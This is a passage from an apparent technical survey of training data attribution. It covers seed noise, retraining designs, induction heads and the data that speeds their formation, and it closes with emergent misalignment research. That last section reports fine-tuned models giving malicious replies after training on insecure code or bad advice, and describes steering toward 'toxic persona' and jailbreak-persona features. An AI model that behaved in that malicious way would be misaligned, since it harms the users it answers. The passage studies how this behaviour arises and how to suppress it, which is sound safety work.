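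Two runs per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it. Vary and colleagues used this correction to reproduce the standard five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs. They also scored EK-FAC at 0.464 on GPT-2 after averaging its estimates over ten models. Quirke and colleagues had reported 0.257 for the same method, model and type of text, so scores from different test setups are not directly comparable.

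A high score on this test does not show that a method can predict the effect of removing a particular group. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the test evaluates only sums of individual examples' scores, and that very different joint effects can have the same individual scores. Suppose a behavior needs at least one example from the pair A₁, A₂ and at least one from the pair B₁, B₂. Four of the six ways to keep two examples produce the behavior, but additive scores give all six the same prediction because the four examples are equally important.

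If ten examples all teach the same fact, a random half of the data omits all ten only about once in a thousand draws, so the test will almost never include the case in which the fact disappears. An investigator who suspects a specific group of examples should remove the whole group, whatever the method's score.

### Why one retrained model proves little

Training the same model twice on the same data usually gives different results, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the final loss varied across training runs of 300-million-parameter models. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both sources of randomness varied, 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If the variances from the two sources had added, varying both would have given a standard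 deviation of about 0.0105. Even a small disturbance seems to produce most of the variation, so fixing one source does little to reduce the noise.

A single run can even show an effect in the wrong direction. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on an artificial bracket language before ordinary text. Across three seeds, the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the average gain on other tasks stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 points. The number of runs an investigator needs therefore depends on φ.

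Sometimes the results form two clusters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a small Qwen model to random values. They then continued training it on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most models scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format. With 10%, some scored near zero while others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, every model scored around 25% or higher. At 10%, the average score would poorly represent a typical model, and a single run could support either conclusion.

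Training runs also differ in when an ability appears. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia model. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at different steps in different runs, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. An investigator who compares one filtered run with one original run at a single checkpoint can mistake a delay for a permanent loss. Measuring φ throughout training avoids this mistake.

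Broad patterns in the data can be more stable. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that the subject areas with the most and least influence were largely the same across seeds in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters. Rankings of individual examples can also be fairly consistent. For the career-advice data and two similar datasets, Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between scores from different seeds of the same model.

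### How many runs are enough

Suppose an investigator trains 12 models on the full data and 12 on filtered data, the number that Paulo and colleagues used for each condition. The misalignment rate has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between runs, and the filtered models are 5 points less misaligned on average. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

4 × √(1/12 + 1/12) ≈ 1.6 points.

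The drop is about three standard errors, which is strong evidence of an effect. With only one run in each condition, the standard error would be 5.7 points, and the same drop would be very weak evidence.

However, the runs may not be fully independent. Paulo and colleagues combined four sets of starting parameters with three data orders, so three runs share each set. If half of the variance comes from the starting parameters and the two conditions use different sets, the standard error rises to 2.3 points, and the drop is only about two standard errors.

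Using the same four sets of seeds in both conditions could reduce the standard error. If a set that produces high misalignment on the full data also does so on the filtered data, its effect cancels out of the comparison and the standard error falls to about 1.2 points. The investigator can check this by testing whether results from runs with the same seeds are correlated across the two conditions.

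### Attribution for a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that seed noise should be part of the question. A training procedure and a dataset determine a probability distribution over possible models, and each run draws one model from it. They define the influence of an example z as

influence(z) = Δ(P_D, P_(D without z)),

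where P_D is the distribution of φ over runs on the full data D, and Δ is a measure of how much two distributions differ. Mean influence compares the averages. Variance influence compares the spreads. Wasserstein influence measures how far the results of one distribution would have to move to match the other. For two equal sets of runs, it comes from sorting both sets, pairing them in order, and taking the root mean square of the gaps.

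Suppose ten models trained on the full data each have a misalignment rate of 30%. When ten models are trained without some of the examples, five have a rate of 0% and five have a rate of 60%. The mean influence is zero because the average is still 30%. But the standard deviation has risen from 0 to 30 points, and the Wasserstein influence is also 30 points. A developer who planned to train only once would want to know about this spread.

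Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder version in a small regression task. One data point had the largest effect on the average prediction. Removing a different point changed the average only modestly but made the predictions of retrained models vary far more. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to choose examples whose removal would make φ less variable, and retraining without those examples confirmed the reduction.

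In this framework, the linear datamodeling score tests only mean influence. The framework also offers an explanation for why influence functions often fail to predict the effect of removing a single example: the effect may be too small to detect through the noise. Suppose removing one example changes misalignment by 0.01 points, and the standard deviation between runs is 4 points. Measuring the effect at two standard errors would then take more than a million runs in each condition.

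Mlodozeniec and colleagues also justify influence functions in a new way, by proving that, under certain conditions on training, the exact derivative through a long run approaches the influence-function estimate plus a remainder that depends on the path training took. In a small regression network, the remainder made little difference to φ. An investigator can therefore train several models, shift each one by its influence estimate, and treat the results as approximate samples of the retrained models. However, the experiments used small networks. Shifting each model slightly is also unlikely to predict jumps from one cluster to another like those in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

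### Finding the mechanism again

A change in behavior after retraining is weak evidence about the internal account unless the investigator also checks the mechanism, and mechanisms vary with the seed too. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 small recurrent networks trained to track whether the number of 1s in a sequence was odd or even. All reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of units that could do the task to a fixed standard had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. This size depends partly on the standard chosen. In one language model, it also changed during training, rising from two attention heads to three and then falling back.

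*Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) studied how models handle conflicting information in a prompt. It intervened on models trained in 25 settings, with three seeds for each, and computed a score between 0 and 1 to identify the mechanism. The score differed by more than 0.3 between seeds in 13 settings. Within a single run it typically varied by only about 0.07 between checkpoints, so measurement noise does not explain the differences. The investigator therefore needs to measure the mechanism in every run, including those on unchanged data.

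To do that, the investigator must decide what counts as the same mechanism in another model. Head 7 of layer 10 may do something different after retraining from scratch. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes that the two components should at least perform the same function. Developing at a similar point in training is further evidence. Makou and colleagues cite research in which networks reliably learned the same algorithm but represented it differently from seed to seed. A search for identical components could therefore miss a mechanism that is still there.

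It is also safer to measure every component that could perform the same function. When *Mechanistic Data Attribution* changed the training data of a 160-million-parameter model, some induction heads became much weaker while others became stronger. Tracking only the weakened heads would have overestimated the effect on the mechanism.

### Four possible outcomes

Retraining the model without the suspect examples can change the behavior, the mechanism, both, or neither, compared with retraining it without randomly chosen examples.

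| Behavior | Mechanism | Data account | Internal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | Supported | Supported, but both changes could have another cause |
| Changes | Stays | Supported | Incomplete, or wrong about this behavior |
| Stays | Changes | Right about the mechanism, wrong about the behavior | The behavior does not require this mechanism |
| Stays | Stays | Not supported at this dose | Not tested |

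If the mechanism and the behavior both change, the mechanism may still not be the cause, since the filtered model may have learned less of everything. A transplant can help settle this. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint at which an ability first appeared and inserted them into the checkpoint just before. Most of the improvement appeared immediately, which is much better evidence of causation than the two changing together.

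If the behavior changes but the mechanism does not, the examples may have affected the behavior through another part of the model. For instance, the direction could still represent harmful advice while later layers no longer use it. The measure of the mechanism may also be too crude to detect a change. Ablating the mechanism in the retrained model shows whether it still contributes to the behavior.

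If retraining without the suspect examples changes the mechanism but not the behavior, retrained models can produce the behavior without that mechanism, as in the earlier example where the circuit weakened but the skill remained. Deleting the examples would then be a poor way to remove the behavior, even though ablating the mechanism in the original model might work well.

If retraining without the suspect examples changes neither the behavior nor the mechanism, those examples may be irrelevant, or other examples may have taught the same thing. Retraining with more of the suspect examples can distinguish between these possibilities. The result doesn't test the internal account, because the mechanism it describes is still there.

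"Stays the same" also needs a margin of error. With the standard error of 1.6 points calculated above, a measured change of zero is compatible with a real drop of about 3 points. The investigator should decide in advance the largest change that would not matter, and train enough models to rule out anything larger.

### Crossing the two interventions

A more informative experiment combines both interventions. The investigator trains some models on the full data and others on filtered data, then measures each with the mechanism intact and with it ablated. An earlier section used this layout to calculate an interaction, but the four results can reveal more than the interaction does, as the invented misalignment rates below show.

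| | Full data | Filtered data, if the model still relies on the direction | Filtered data, if the model mostly uses another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction intact | 40% | 8% | 26% |
| Direction ablated | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Effect of ablation | 30 points | 6 points | 6 points |

The interaction contrast is the effect of ablation on full data minus its effect on filtered data. It is the same in both cases:

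(40 − 10) − (8 − 2) = 24 points
(40 − 10) − (26 − 20) = 24 points.

The two cases have different explanations, however. In the first, ablating the direction removes three quarters of the misalignment whether or not the training data was filtered. The suspect examples strengthened the behavior, and what remains of it after filtering still depends mostly on the direction, so the two accounts are compatible. In the second, ablation removes less than a quarter of the misalignment that remains after filtering. The models trained on filtered data produce harmful answers mostly in some other way, so the internal account of the original model does not describe them well.

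Ablation requires no further training, so the crossed experiment takes no more training runs than the filtering experiment alone. Calculating the effect of ablation within each model also makes the comparison more precise, because it cancels any seed effect that shifts the measurements with and without ablation equally. If the effect of ablation has a standard deviation of 4 points across models, 12 models per condition again give a standard error of 1.6 points for the difference in that effect between conditions.

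Both interventions need random controls. The controls for the data are the random removals described above, and those for the mechanism are ablations of random components or directions of similar size. One random ablation may not be enough. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that ablating one random set of heads in Pythia 1B gave 36% on an induction measure, compared with a baseline of 4%, while eight more random sets averaged 8%. In OLMo 1B, one set would have been enough because the random sets differed by only about one percentage point.

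The investigator must also specify when the ablation happens. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) describes a model that learned an unwanted behavior from texts warning against it. Setting four suspect features to zero while the model generated its answers left the behavior at 88%. Keeping the identified features at zero throughout fine-tuning reduced it to 0%. Ablation during training changes what the model learns, so it tests how the behavior develops. In the crossed design, the investigator should ablate the features after training.

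### Where retraining falls short

The biggest obstacle is the cost of retraining. A crossed experiment that compares full, filtered and randomly reduced data, with 12 runs per condition, takes 36 training runs. That is feasible for a short fine-tuning run, but not for pretraining a frontier model. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* calculated influence scores for models of up to 7 billion parameters, but retrained only models of up to 160 million because retraining larger ones would have been too expensive.

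Resetting a few layers, as Zhao and colleagues did, produces many different runs with much less compute. But the remaining layers keep what they learned in the original training, so these runs provide little evidence about a mechanism that formed in those layers.

Small models are another substitute, but their results can be misleading. When exam questions made up 10% of the training data, the scores of Zhao and colleagues' 0.5-billion-parameter models fell into two clusters, while every 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or higher. Removing half of those questions could therefore eliminate the ability in a small model and barely affect a larger one. Influence scores also lose some accuracy when researchers use them to filter data for a different model, as a later section describes.

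Retraining may create a different mechanism from the one the investigator was trying to explain. The investigator can learn from the new model what this kind of training tends to produce, but the internal account may concern one model already in use. Biderman and colleagues note that researchers who find a circuit in one model usually do not know whether it exists in a model trained with another seed. They have more confidence in a link between a mechanism and a behavior when it holds throughout training and in different settings.

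The models trained on unchanged data show how serious this problem is. If 11 of 12 contain the mechanism, its absence after filtering is informative. If only four do, the original model has the mechanism partly because of its random seed, and no list of training examples can fully explain why it is there.

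## Induction heads: influential examples that turn out to be replaceable

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely as the next token. For example, if a news story mentions "Dr Okafor" and later repeats "Dr", an induction head raises the logit of "Okafor".

This takes two heads in different layers. First, a previous-token head adds a record of the preceding token to each token's vector, so the vector for "Okafor" now includes the fact that "Dr" came just before it. When the model reaches the second "Dr", the induction head attends to the earlier position whose record matches "Dr", which is "Okafor", and copies that token to the output. The rule works for any A and B, including random strings the model has never seen.

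*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behavior on repeated random sequences. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and increases that token's logit. The usual induction score measures only the average share of attention, from 0 to 1, that a head gives to that token. During training, the score stays low and then climbs steeply. Induction heads are a convenient test for explanations based on training data because the mechanism is well understood, forms at an identifiable time, and appears in models small enough to retrain.

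### Tracing a head to its training examples

*Mechanistic Data Attribution*, by Jianhui Chen, Yuzhang Luo and Liangming Pan, adapts influence functions to a single component of a model. The method has three stages:

1. Find the component with a monitoring score, such as the induction score, and isolate its parameters.
2. Estimate how much each training example strengthened or weakened the component.
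3. Read the top-ranked examples, then retrain the model with them removed or duplicated.

The influence formula in the second stage is

I(z) = −∇_h L(z)ᵀ H_h⁻¹ ∇_h f.

∇_h is the gradient with respect to the head's parameters, L(z) is the training loss on example z, and H_h is the curvature of the loss within those parameters, which EK-FAC approximates. The function f replaces the usual test loss and measures how well the head performs its task. A positive I(z) means that upweighting z would strengthen the head, the opposite of the sign convention used earlier for removing an example.

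For induction heads, the team computes f on M random sequences that repeat:

f = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_t r_t · u(y_t).

At position t, r_t is the head's output, y_t is the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared, and u(y_t) is the vector that the model uses to compute y_t's logit. So f is the amount that the head itself adds to the logits of the tokens it should copy. When the team selected examples with a version of f based only on attention, those examples had a weaker effect on the head.

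The formula counts only an example's direct effect on the head's own parameters. An induction head can't work without a previous-token head, so an example that mainly trained the previous-token head could be important for induction and still get a low score. The team chose this restriction because tracing influence through earlier heads would mix the two heads' contributions.

### What the rankings contained

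The retraining experiments used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. To keep the computation manageable, the team scored only the examples from the stretch of training in which the head formed. For the 14-million-parameter model, this was steps 1,000 to 1,999, which contain 1,024,000 text sequences.

The scores were very uneven. Among examples with positive scores, the top 10% carried up to half of the total influence, so each had, on average, up to nine times the influence of an example outside that group. But the other 90% still carried at least half, an early hint that the top examples might not be indispensable.

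Many of the top examples looked like junk. One was an XML file of color settings in which long, nearly identical strings of encoded data recurred. Others included LaTeX, computer code, database records, and the string "Aczg" repeated many times. In such text, a model that finds the earlier occurrence of a string can predict most of what follows by copying. In OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the top examples were more varied and included lists of search phrases and tables of monthly figures, but the team did not retrain those models to check these examples.

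Simple repetition does not fully explain the rankings. The comparison set had the same repeated phrases as the top-ranked examples, and the team had also matched it for entropy and subject area. Adding the top-ranked examples to the training data still strengthened the head more than adding the comparison set did.

In the smallest model, the three strongest induction heads also shared many of their top examples, but they shared far fewer with three heads that had other functions. Deleting or duplicating the examples chosen for one induction head changed the other induction heads too. The scores therefore seem to identify text that teaches induction in general, rather than text specific to the head the team started from.

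Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, offer a contrasting case, in which a measure related to influence separated two tasks within one model. They trained a small transformer to do addition and division modulo 97, and then sampled parameter settings near the trained one, as Bayesian influence functions do. For each pair of problems z and z′, they measured the covariance of the two losses across these samples:

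K(z, z′) = Cov[L(z), L(z′)].

The losses on two problems should tend to rise and fall together if the problems depend on the same parameters, and theory predicts that their covariance is zero if the problems depend on entirely separate ones. Across 10,000 problems, the covariances between addition and division were close to zero, while those within each task were much larger. A map of the results showed one cluster for each task and a small extra cluster for divisions of zero, where the answer is always zero.

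Keenan and colleagues cite this as showing that influence captures reliance on distinct circuits. Adam and colleagues are more cautious, describing their measure as correlational, not causal, and they did not work out how the model performs either task. The two tasks also used separate vocabularies, so some of the separation could come from the parameters that represent the input tokens. To confirm that there are two circuits, a researcher would have to find the components behind addition, ablate them, and check that the model can still do division.

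### Deleting and duplicating the top examples

The team then retrained the Pythia models with changes to about 10% of the examples in the window. Masking the gradients of the top-ranked examples suppressed or delayed the induction head's formation, and duplicating them made the head form sooner. Doing either to random examples had little effect. Previous-token heads responded in the same way to their own top-ranked examples. This is good evidence that the rankings contain information about what strengthens a head.

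However, the models trained with deletions and those trained with duplicates eventually reached similar induction scores. The paper concludes that the formation of these heads is a "collective property" of the training data, and that the top examples mainly affect how fast the heads form.

Three further results support this conclusion:

- **Timing.** Influential examples were spread evenly through the window, although the head formed abruptly. When the team replaced the top examples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with top examples from earlier or later steps, the replacements worked too, and clearly better than random ones.
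- **Artificial text.** The team had a language model describe the patterns in the top examples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised the smallest model's induction score from 0.43 to 0.49 at the end of the window. Patterns from the smallest model even worked better in the largest one than the largest model's own patterns did.
- **Random masking.** The head still developed when the team masked 95% of the examples in the window.

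The head evidently does not need any particular set of examples from the window, but the masking experiment does not show that it can form without repetitive text. The team chose the masked examples at random, so the remaining 5% had the same mix of text as before. The model still learned from about 51 of the 1,024 sequences in each training step, and around five of those would have been among the top 10%.

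The difference between changing the amount of data and changing the mix may also explain why deleting a well-chosen 10% of examples delays the head, while masking a random 95% doesn't prevent it from forming. Random masking makes each update noisier but leaves its average direction about the same, and Pythia's optimizer rescales updates, so a smaller total gradient doesn't necessarily mean a smaller step. Deleting the most influential examples makes the average update less favorable to copying. The paper instead suggests that the head forms once the model has seen enough data, and that influential examples help it reach that point sooner. But if the number of examples were what mattered, masking 95% of them should make the head take about 20 times as many steps to form.

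### Were the examples necessary or sufficient?

The experiments support the claim that the top examples speed up the head's formation and that other examples can take their place. The paper goes further, describing the examples as "necessary" because deleting them suppressed or delayed the head, and as sufficient because duplicating them sped it up. Neither word fits the results well. The head still formed without the examples, only later. Showing that they were sufficient would have required training a model on them without the rest of the data, but the team added the copies to ordinary training data that already produced the head.

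The training examples in this case are redundant with one another, so influence scores can correctly identify the ones that strengthen the induction head most and still be poor evidence of whether the head would form without them.

The deletion experiment doesn't show whether repetitive text as a whole is necessary, because the team removed only the top-ranked examples within the window. The remaining text and the later data still contained plenty of repetition. Other researchers have tested the broader claim by intervening on repetitive text as a class.

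In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet reweighted tokens in the training data of a language model with 3 million parameters. Giving more weight to induction patterns produced earlier and stronger induction heads, while suppressing those patterns prevented the circuit from forming.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model after excluding from the loss every token that it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair of tokens. The excluded tokens, 31.7% of the total, remained in the model's input. After 5,000 steps, the model continued random repeated sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. A model with the same number of tokens excluded from the loss at random scored 93.5%, so having fewer tokens in the loss did not by itself cause the drop.

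Some induction-like attention remained even then. One head eventually reached an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 of the 128 heads in the normal model. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads lowered the logit of the token they should have copied.

| What the researchers removed | Model size | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% of examples in the window | 14–160 million | Little effect on the head |
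| Top-ranked 10% of examples in the window | 14–160 million | Head formed later, with a similar final score |
| Random 95% of examples in the window | 14 million | Head still developed |
| Loss on all tokens predictable by copying | 1 billion | Few strong heads, and much less copying |
| Induction patterns, by reducing their weight | 3 million | Circuit did not form |

Whether induction heads form depends on the structure of the data as well as its surface statistics. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, trained identical models on two artificial languages. In one, each token depended only on the few tokens before it, and no induction heads formed. In the other, a grammar organized the text into documents, sentences and phrases, and each document had its own set of frequent words. Induction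 heads formed in that language after about 6,000 training steps. The researchers attribute the difference to the hierarchy. The document-specific vocabulary may also have contributed, since it makes earlier words in a document useful for predicting later ones.

An induction head is therefore best attributed to a kind of text, and the top-ranked examples are good instances of it. A developer who deleted only those examples to prevent the head from forming would probably just delay it.

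### Do induction heads cause in-context learning?

In-context learning means using earlier parts of a prompt to do better on later parts, without changing the model's parameters. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most of it. They found that both appear at the same point in training, and that ablating induction heads in small models greatly reduces in-context learning. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational, and they called it preliminary and indirect.

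*Mechanistic Data Attribution* claims direct causal evidence for this link. The team measured in-context learning as

loss on token 500 − average loss on the first 50 tokens,

so a more negative score means that the model benefits more from context. Deleting the top-ranked examples weakened both the induction head and in-context learning, and duplicating them strengthened both.

The experiment shows that changing the data affected both induction heads and the model's use of earlier text, but not that one caused the other. XML files and repetitive code could strengthen induction heads and, separately, teach other parts of the model to use earlier text. The paper partly concedes this, saying that "latent confounders remain a possibility". Duplicating the examples barely changed the model's general language-modeling loss or its factual recall, which rules out the simple explanation that they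 make the model learn everything faster. It doesn't rule out a confounder that affects only how the model uses context.

Ablating the induction heads in the retrained models would help separate the two explanations. The team ablated the target head, but it measured the effect on an artificial copying task and not on in-context learning. It did not run the crossed design described earlier, which involves training models with and without the top examples, then measuring in-context learning with the induction heads intact and ablated. The table gives invented results for that design, with the score's sign reversed so that higher is better.

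| | Original data | Top examples deleted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads intact | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Heads ablated, if the data acts through them | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Heads ablated, if the data acts another way | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

If ablating the induction heads removes the difference between the two training conditions, the data probably affected in-context learning through those heads. If the difference remains, it came from other parts of the model. A partial reduction would suggest that both contributed.

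The researcher should ablate all the induction heads together, because in the 160-million-parameter model some grew stronger as others weakened. Repeating the test at several points in training would show whether the deletion only delayed in-context learning.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, ran a similar experiment with a different measure of in-context learning. They mixed snippets into the training data, each containing a sequence of 20 random tokens twice in a row. They then tested models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on tasks with ten worked examples in the prompt. The snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers of the two smaller models, but did not consistently improve performance. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best.

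They then ablated the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores. In the largest models, this lowered performance by 19.5% when the model had been trained on natural text alone and by 14.5% when it had been trained with the snippets. Ablating random heads lowered it by 4.0% and 2.6%, respectively. The added data therefore did not make the model depend more on its induction heads, and may have made it depend on them less. But the measurements are noisy. In the smallest model trained on natural text, ablating random heads improved performance by 17%.

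The two studies measure different things. The score in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* compares losses early and late in a text, while Sabry and Belz tested few-shot learning, which means doing a new task from examples in the prompt. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* says in its lay summary that it has evidence that induction circuits are directly responsible for learning new tasks from examples, but its experiment did not test that ability.

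Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ablated heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They found that few-shot learning depended mainly on function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads hurt few-shot learning about as little as ablating random heads. Earlier studies had found larger effects, probably because some heads are of both types.

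Yin and Steinhardt found that in models above 345 million parameters, the difference between early and late losses depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads. In models below 160 million, ablating either kind had no clear effect compared with ablating random heads. This casts some doubt on the causal claim, since three of the four models in the retraining experiments had fewer than 160 million parameters. But the ablations were done on fully trained models, and induction heads may matter more while they are forming.

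Şahin and colleagues' model provides a more direct test because it learned with little pressure to copy. They gave it 34 tasks that required it to answer from its own knowledge, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". Its average accuracy was 19.5%, close to the normal model's 20.6%. When they excluded the right answer from the examples in the prompt, it scored 22.1% and the normal model scored 15.1%. Few-shot learning of this kind can therefore develop without the usual burst of induction heads, although these accuracies are low and the main comparison used one training run per condition.

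The same model did badly on the early-versus-late loss measure. When Şahin and colleagues calculated that measure only on tokens that copying could not predict, the difference between the two models disappeared, so the measure seems to reflect mostly how well a model copies repeated text. Strengthening induction heads should improve such a score. The causal claim in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* is therefore plausible for copying but has little support for few-shot learning.

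Induction heads could still help few-shot learning develop. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads and change roles during training, which ablating a finished model would not reveal. But function vector heads also developed in Şahin and colleagues' model, so they apparently don't require the usual surge of induction heads.

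## Emergent misalignment: a shared internal direction and model-specific examples

Jan Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws, and the model began giving malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational, so the flawed code can't be the whole cause.

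The measured rate of emergent misalignment depends on which questions researchers ask and how they score the replies. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Betley's team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that re-scoring the same replies with another judge or threshold also changes the rate substantially. It is therefore safest to compare each study's rate with that study's own controls.

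### Persona features

Wang and colleagues got the same effect from bad advice in eight fields, including health, car maintenance and personal finance. To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, they compared it with its fine-tuned versions on 44 prompts, using a sparse autoencoder to measure how much more active each of 2.1 million features had become. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases, steered the original model along each one, and picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

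The strongest feature, named "toxic persona", is most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it activates on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several of the other nine features activate on sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Steering GPT-4o toward the toxic persona made it misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned models away from that persona suppressed their misalignment.

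Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss on a dataset of bad car advice, because it makes such advice more likely. But the character also does other things, such as recommending crimes, so the model becomes more likely to do those too.

The toxic persona feature was also a more sensitive measure than the misalignment rate. Wang and colleagues trained models on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share that were bad. The feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. An investigator who used only the misalignment rate as φ would have concluded that the bad examples had no effect at 5%.

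Vetter and colleagues extended this work to four open models and added a control, in which they steered 50 features per model, chosen at random from those that had become most active. In the three models for which they give averages, the best misalignment rate for a random feature averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for features chosen for their meaning. Steering in general therefore doesn't make a model misaligned. They also reduced misalignment by strengthening features that fine-tuning had weakened, such as one for the model's role as an assistant.

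Directions show where the model represents the trait, but not which components produce it. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for those components in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. They inserted each attention head's output from a fine-tuned copy into the original model and measured how far the activations moved toward that copy's misalignment direction. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in all three copies. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the original model's while the copy generated its replies.

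*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* intervened during training instead. Qwen2.5-14B processed the same answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations between the two gave a small set of directions that existed before any harmful fine-tuning. The experiment removed those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning.

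| Intervention | Model | Rate without it | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer toward a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature | Gemma 3 27B, aligned | 0% | 62.1% |
| Steer toward an assistant-role feature | Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Steer toward a safety-warning feature | Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Replace five attention heads | Qwen2.5 3B, medical | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Replace five attention heads | Qwen2.5 3B, financial | 50.7% | 12.5% |
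| Replace five attention heads | Qwen2.5 3B, sports | 41.7% | 11.1% |
| Remove persona directions during fine-tuning | Qwen2.5 14B | 27.7% | 0% |

Replacing random heads in the same layers left the rates at 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%, so the chosen heads matter. However, this test used only nine prompts. The remaining misalignment could come from other heads or from MLP layers, which Haseeb and Tahir did not rank.

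Removing the persona directions produced the 0% in the last row, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data. The intervention may therefore have prevented misalignment by blocking most of what the model would have learned, although removing random directions had no such effect.

A feature that can cause misalignment may not be the one causing it in a given model. Vetter and colleagues found that, in Qwen and Gemma 2, suppressing the features that induced the most misalignment in aligned models did not reliably reduce it in misaligned ones. To explain a particular model's misalignment by a feature, researchers therefore need to suppress that feature in that model and check whether misalignment falls.

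### How widely models share the direction

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues made a stronger claim in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They computed a vector by subtracting a model's average activations on aligned replies from those on misaligned replies. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, adding this vector made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models more aligned. Models trained on different datasets had very similar vectors, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions).

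*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested more varied datasets and found that harmful data does not always produce the same direction, so a single direction may not work as a general repair. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In Qwen2.5-32B, the direction from bad medical advice had a similarity of only 0.46 to the direction from the same advice rewritten as programming tasks.

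They then ablated both directions in the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Ablating its own direction lowered misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. Ablating random directions would show how much of that rise comes from disturbing the model in general. Whatever the cause, a developer who used a direction from another dataset could have made the model more misaligned.

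The format of the training data also affects misalignment, which fell by 52.5% on average when Li and colleagues changed the format and kept the content. They could also predict where misalignment would appear by measuring, before fine-tuning, how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the model's activations. The fine-tuned model gave more harmful replies to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer that worked best, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations before fine-tuning predict alignment scores afterward.

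Li and colleagues regard this as evidence against the persona explanation, because models that they only prompted to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The result shows that fine-tuning and an evil system prompt have different effects. But fine-tuning could strengthen a persona mainly for requests that resemble the training data, in which case the persona's influence would also fade as requests became less similar to that data.

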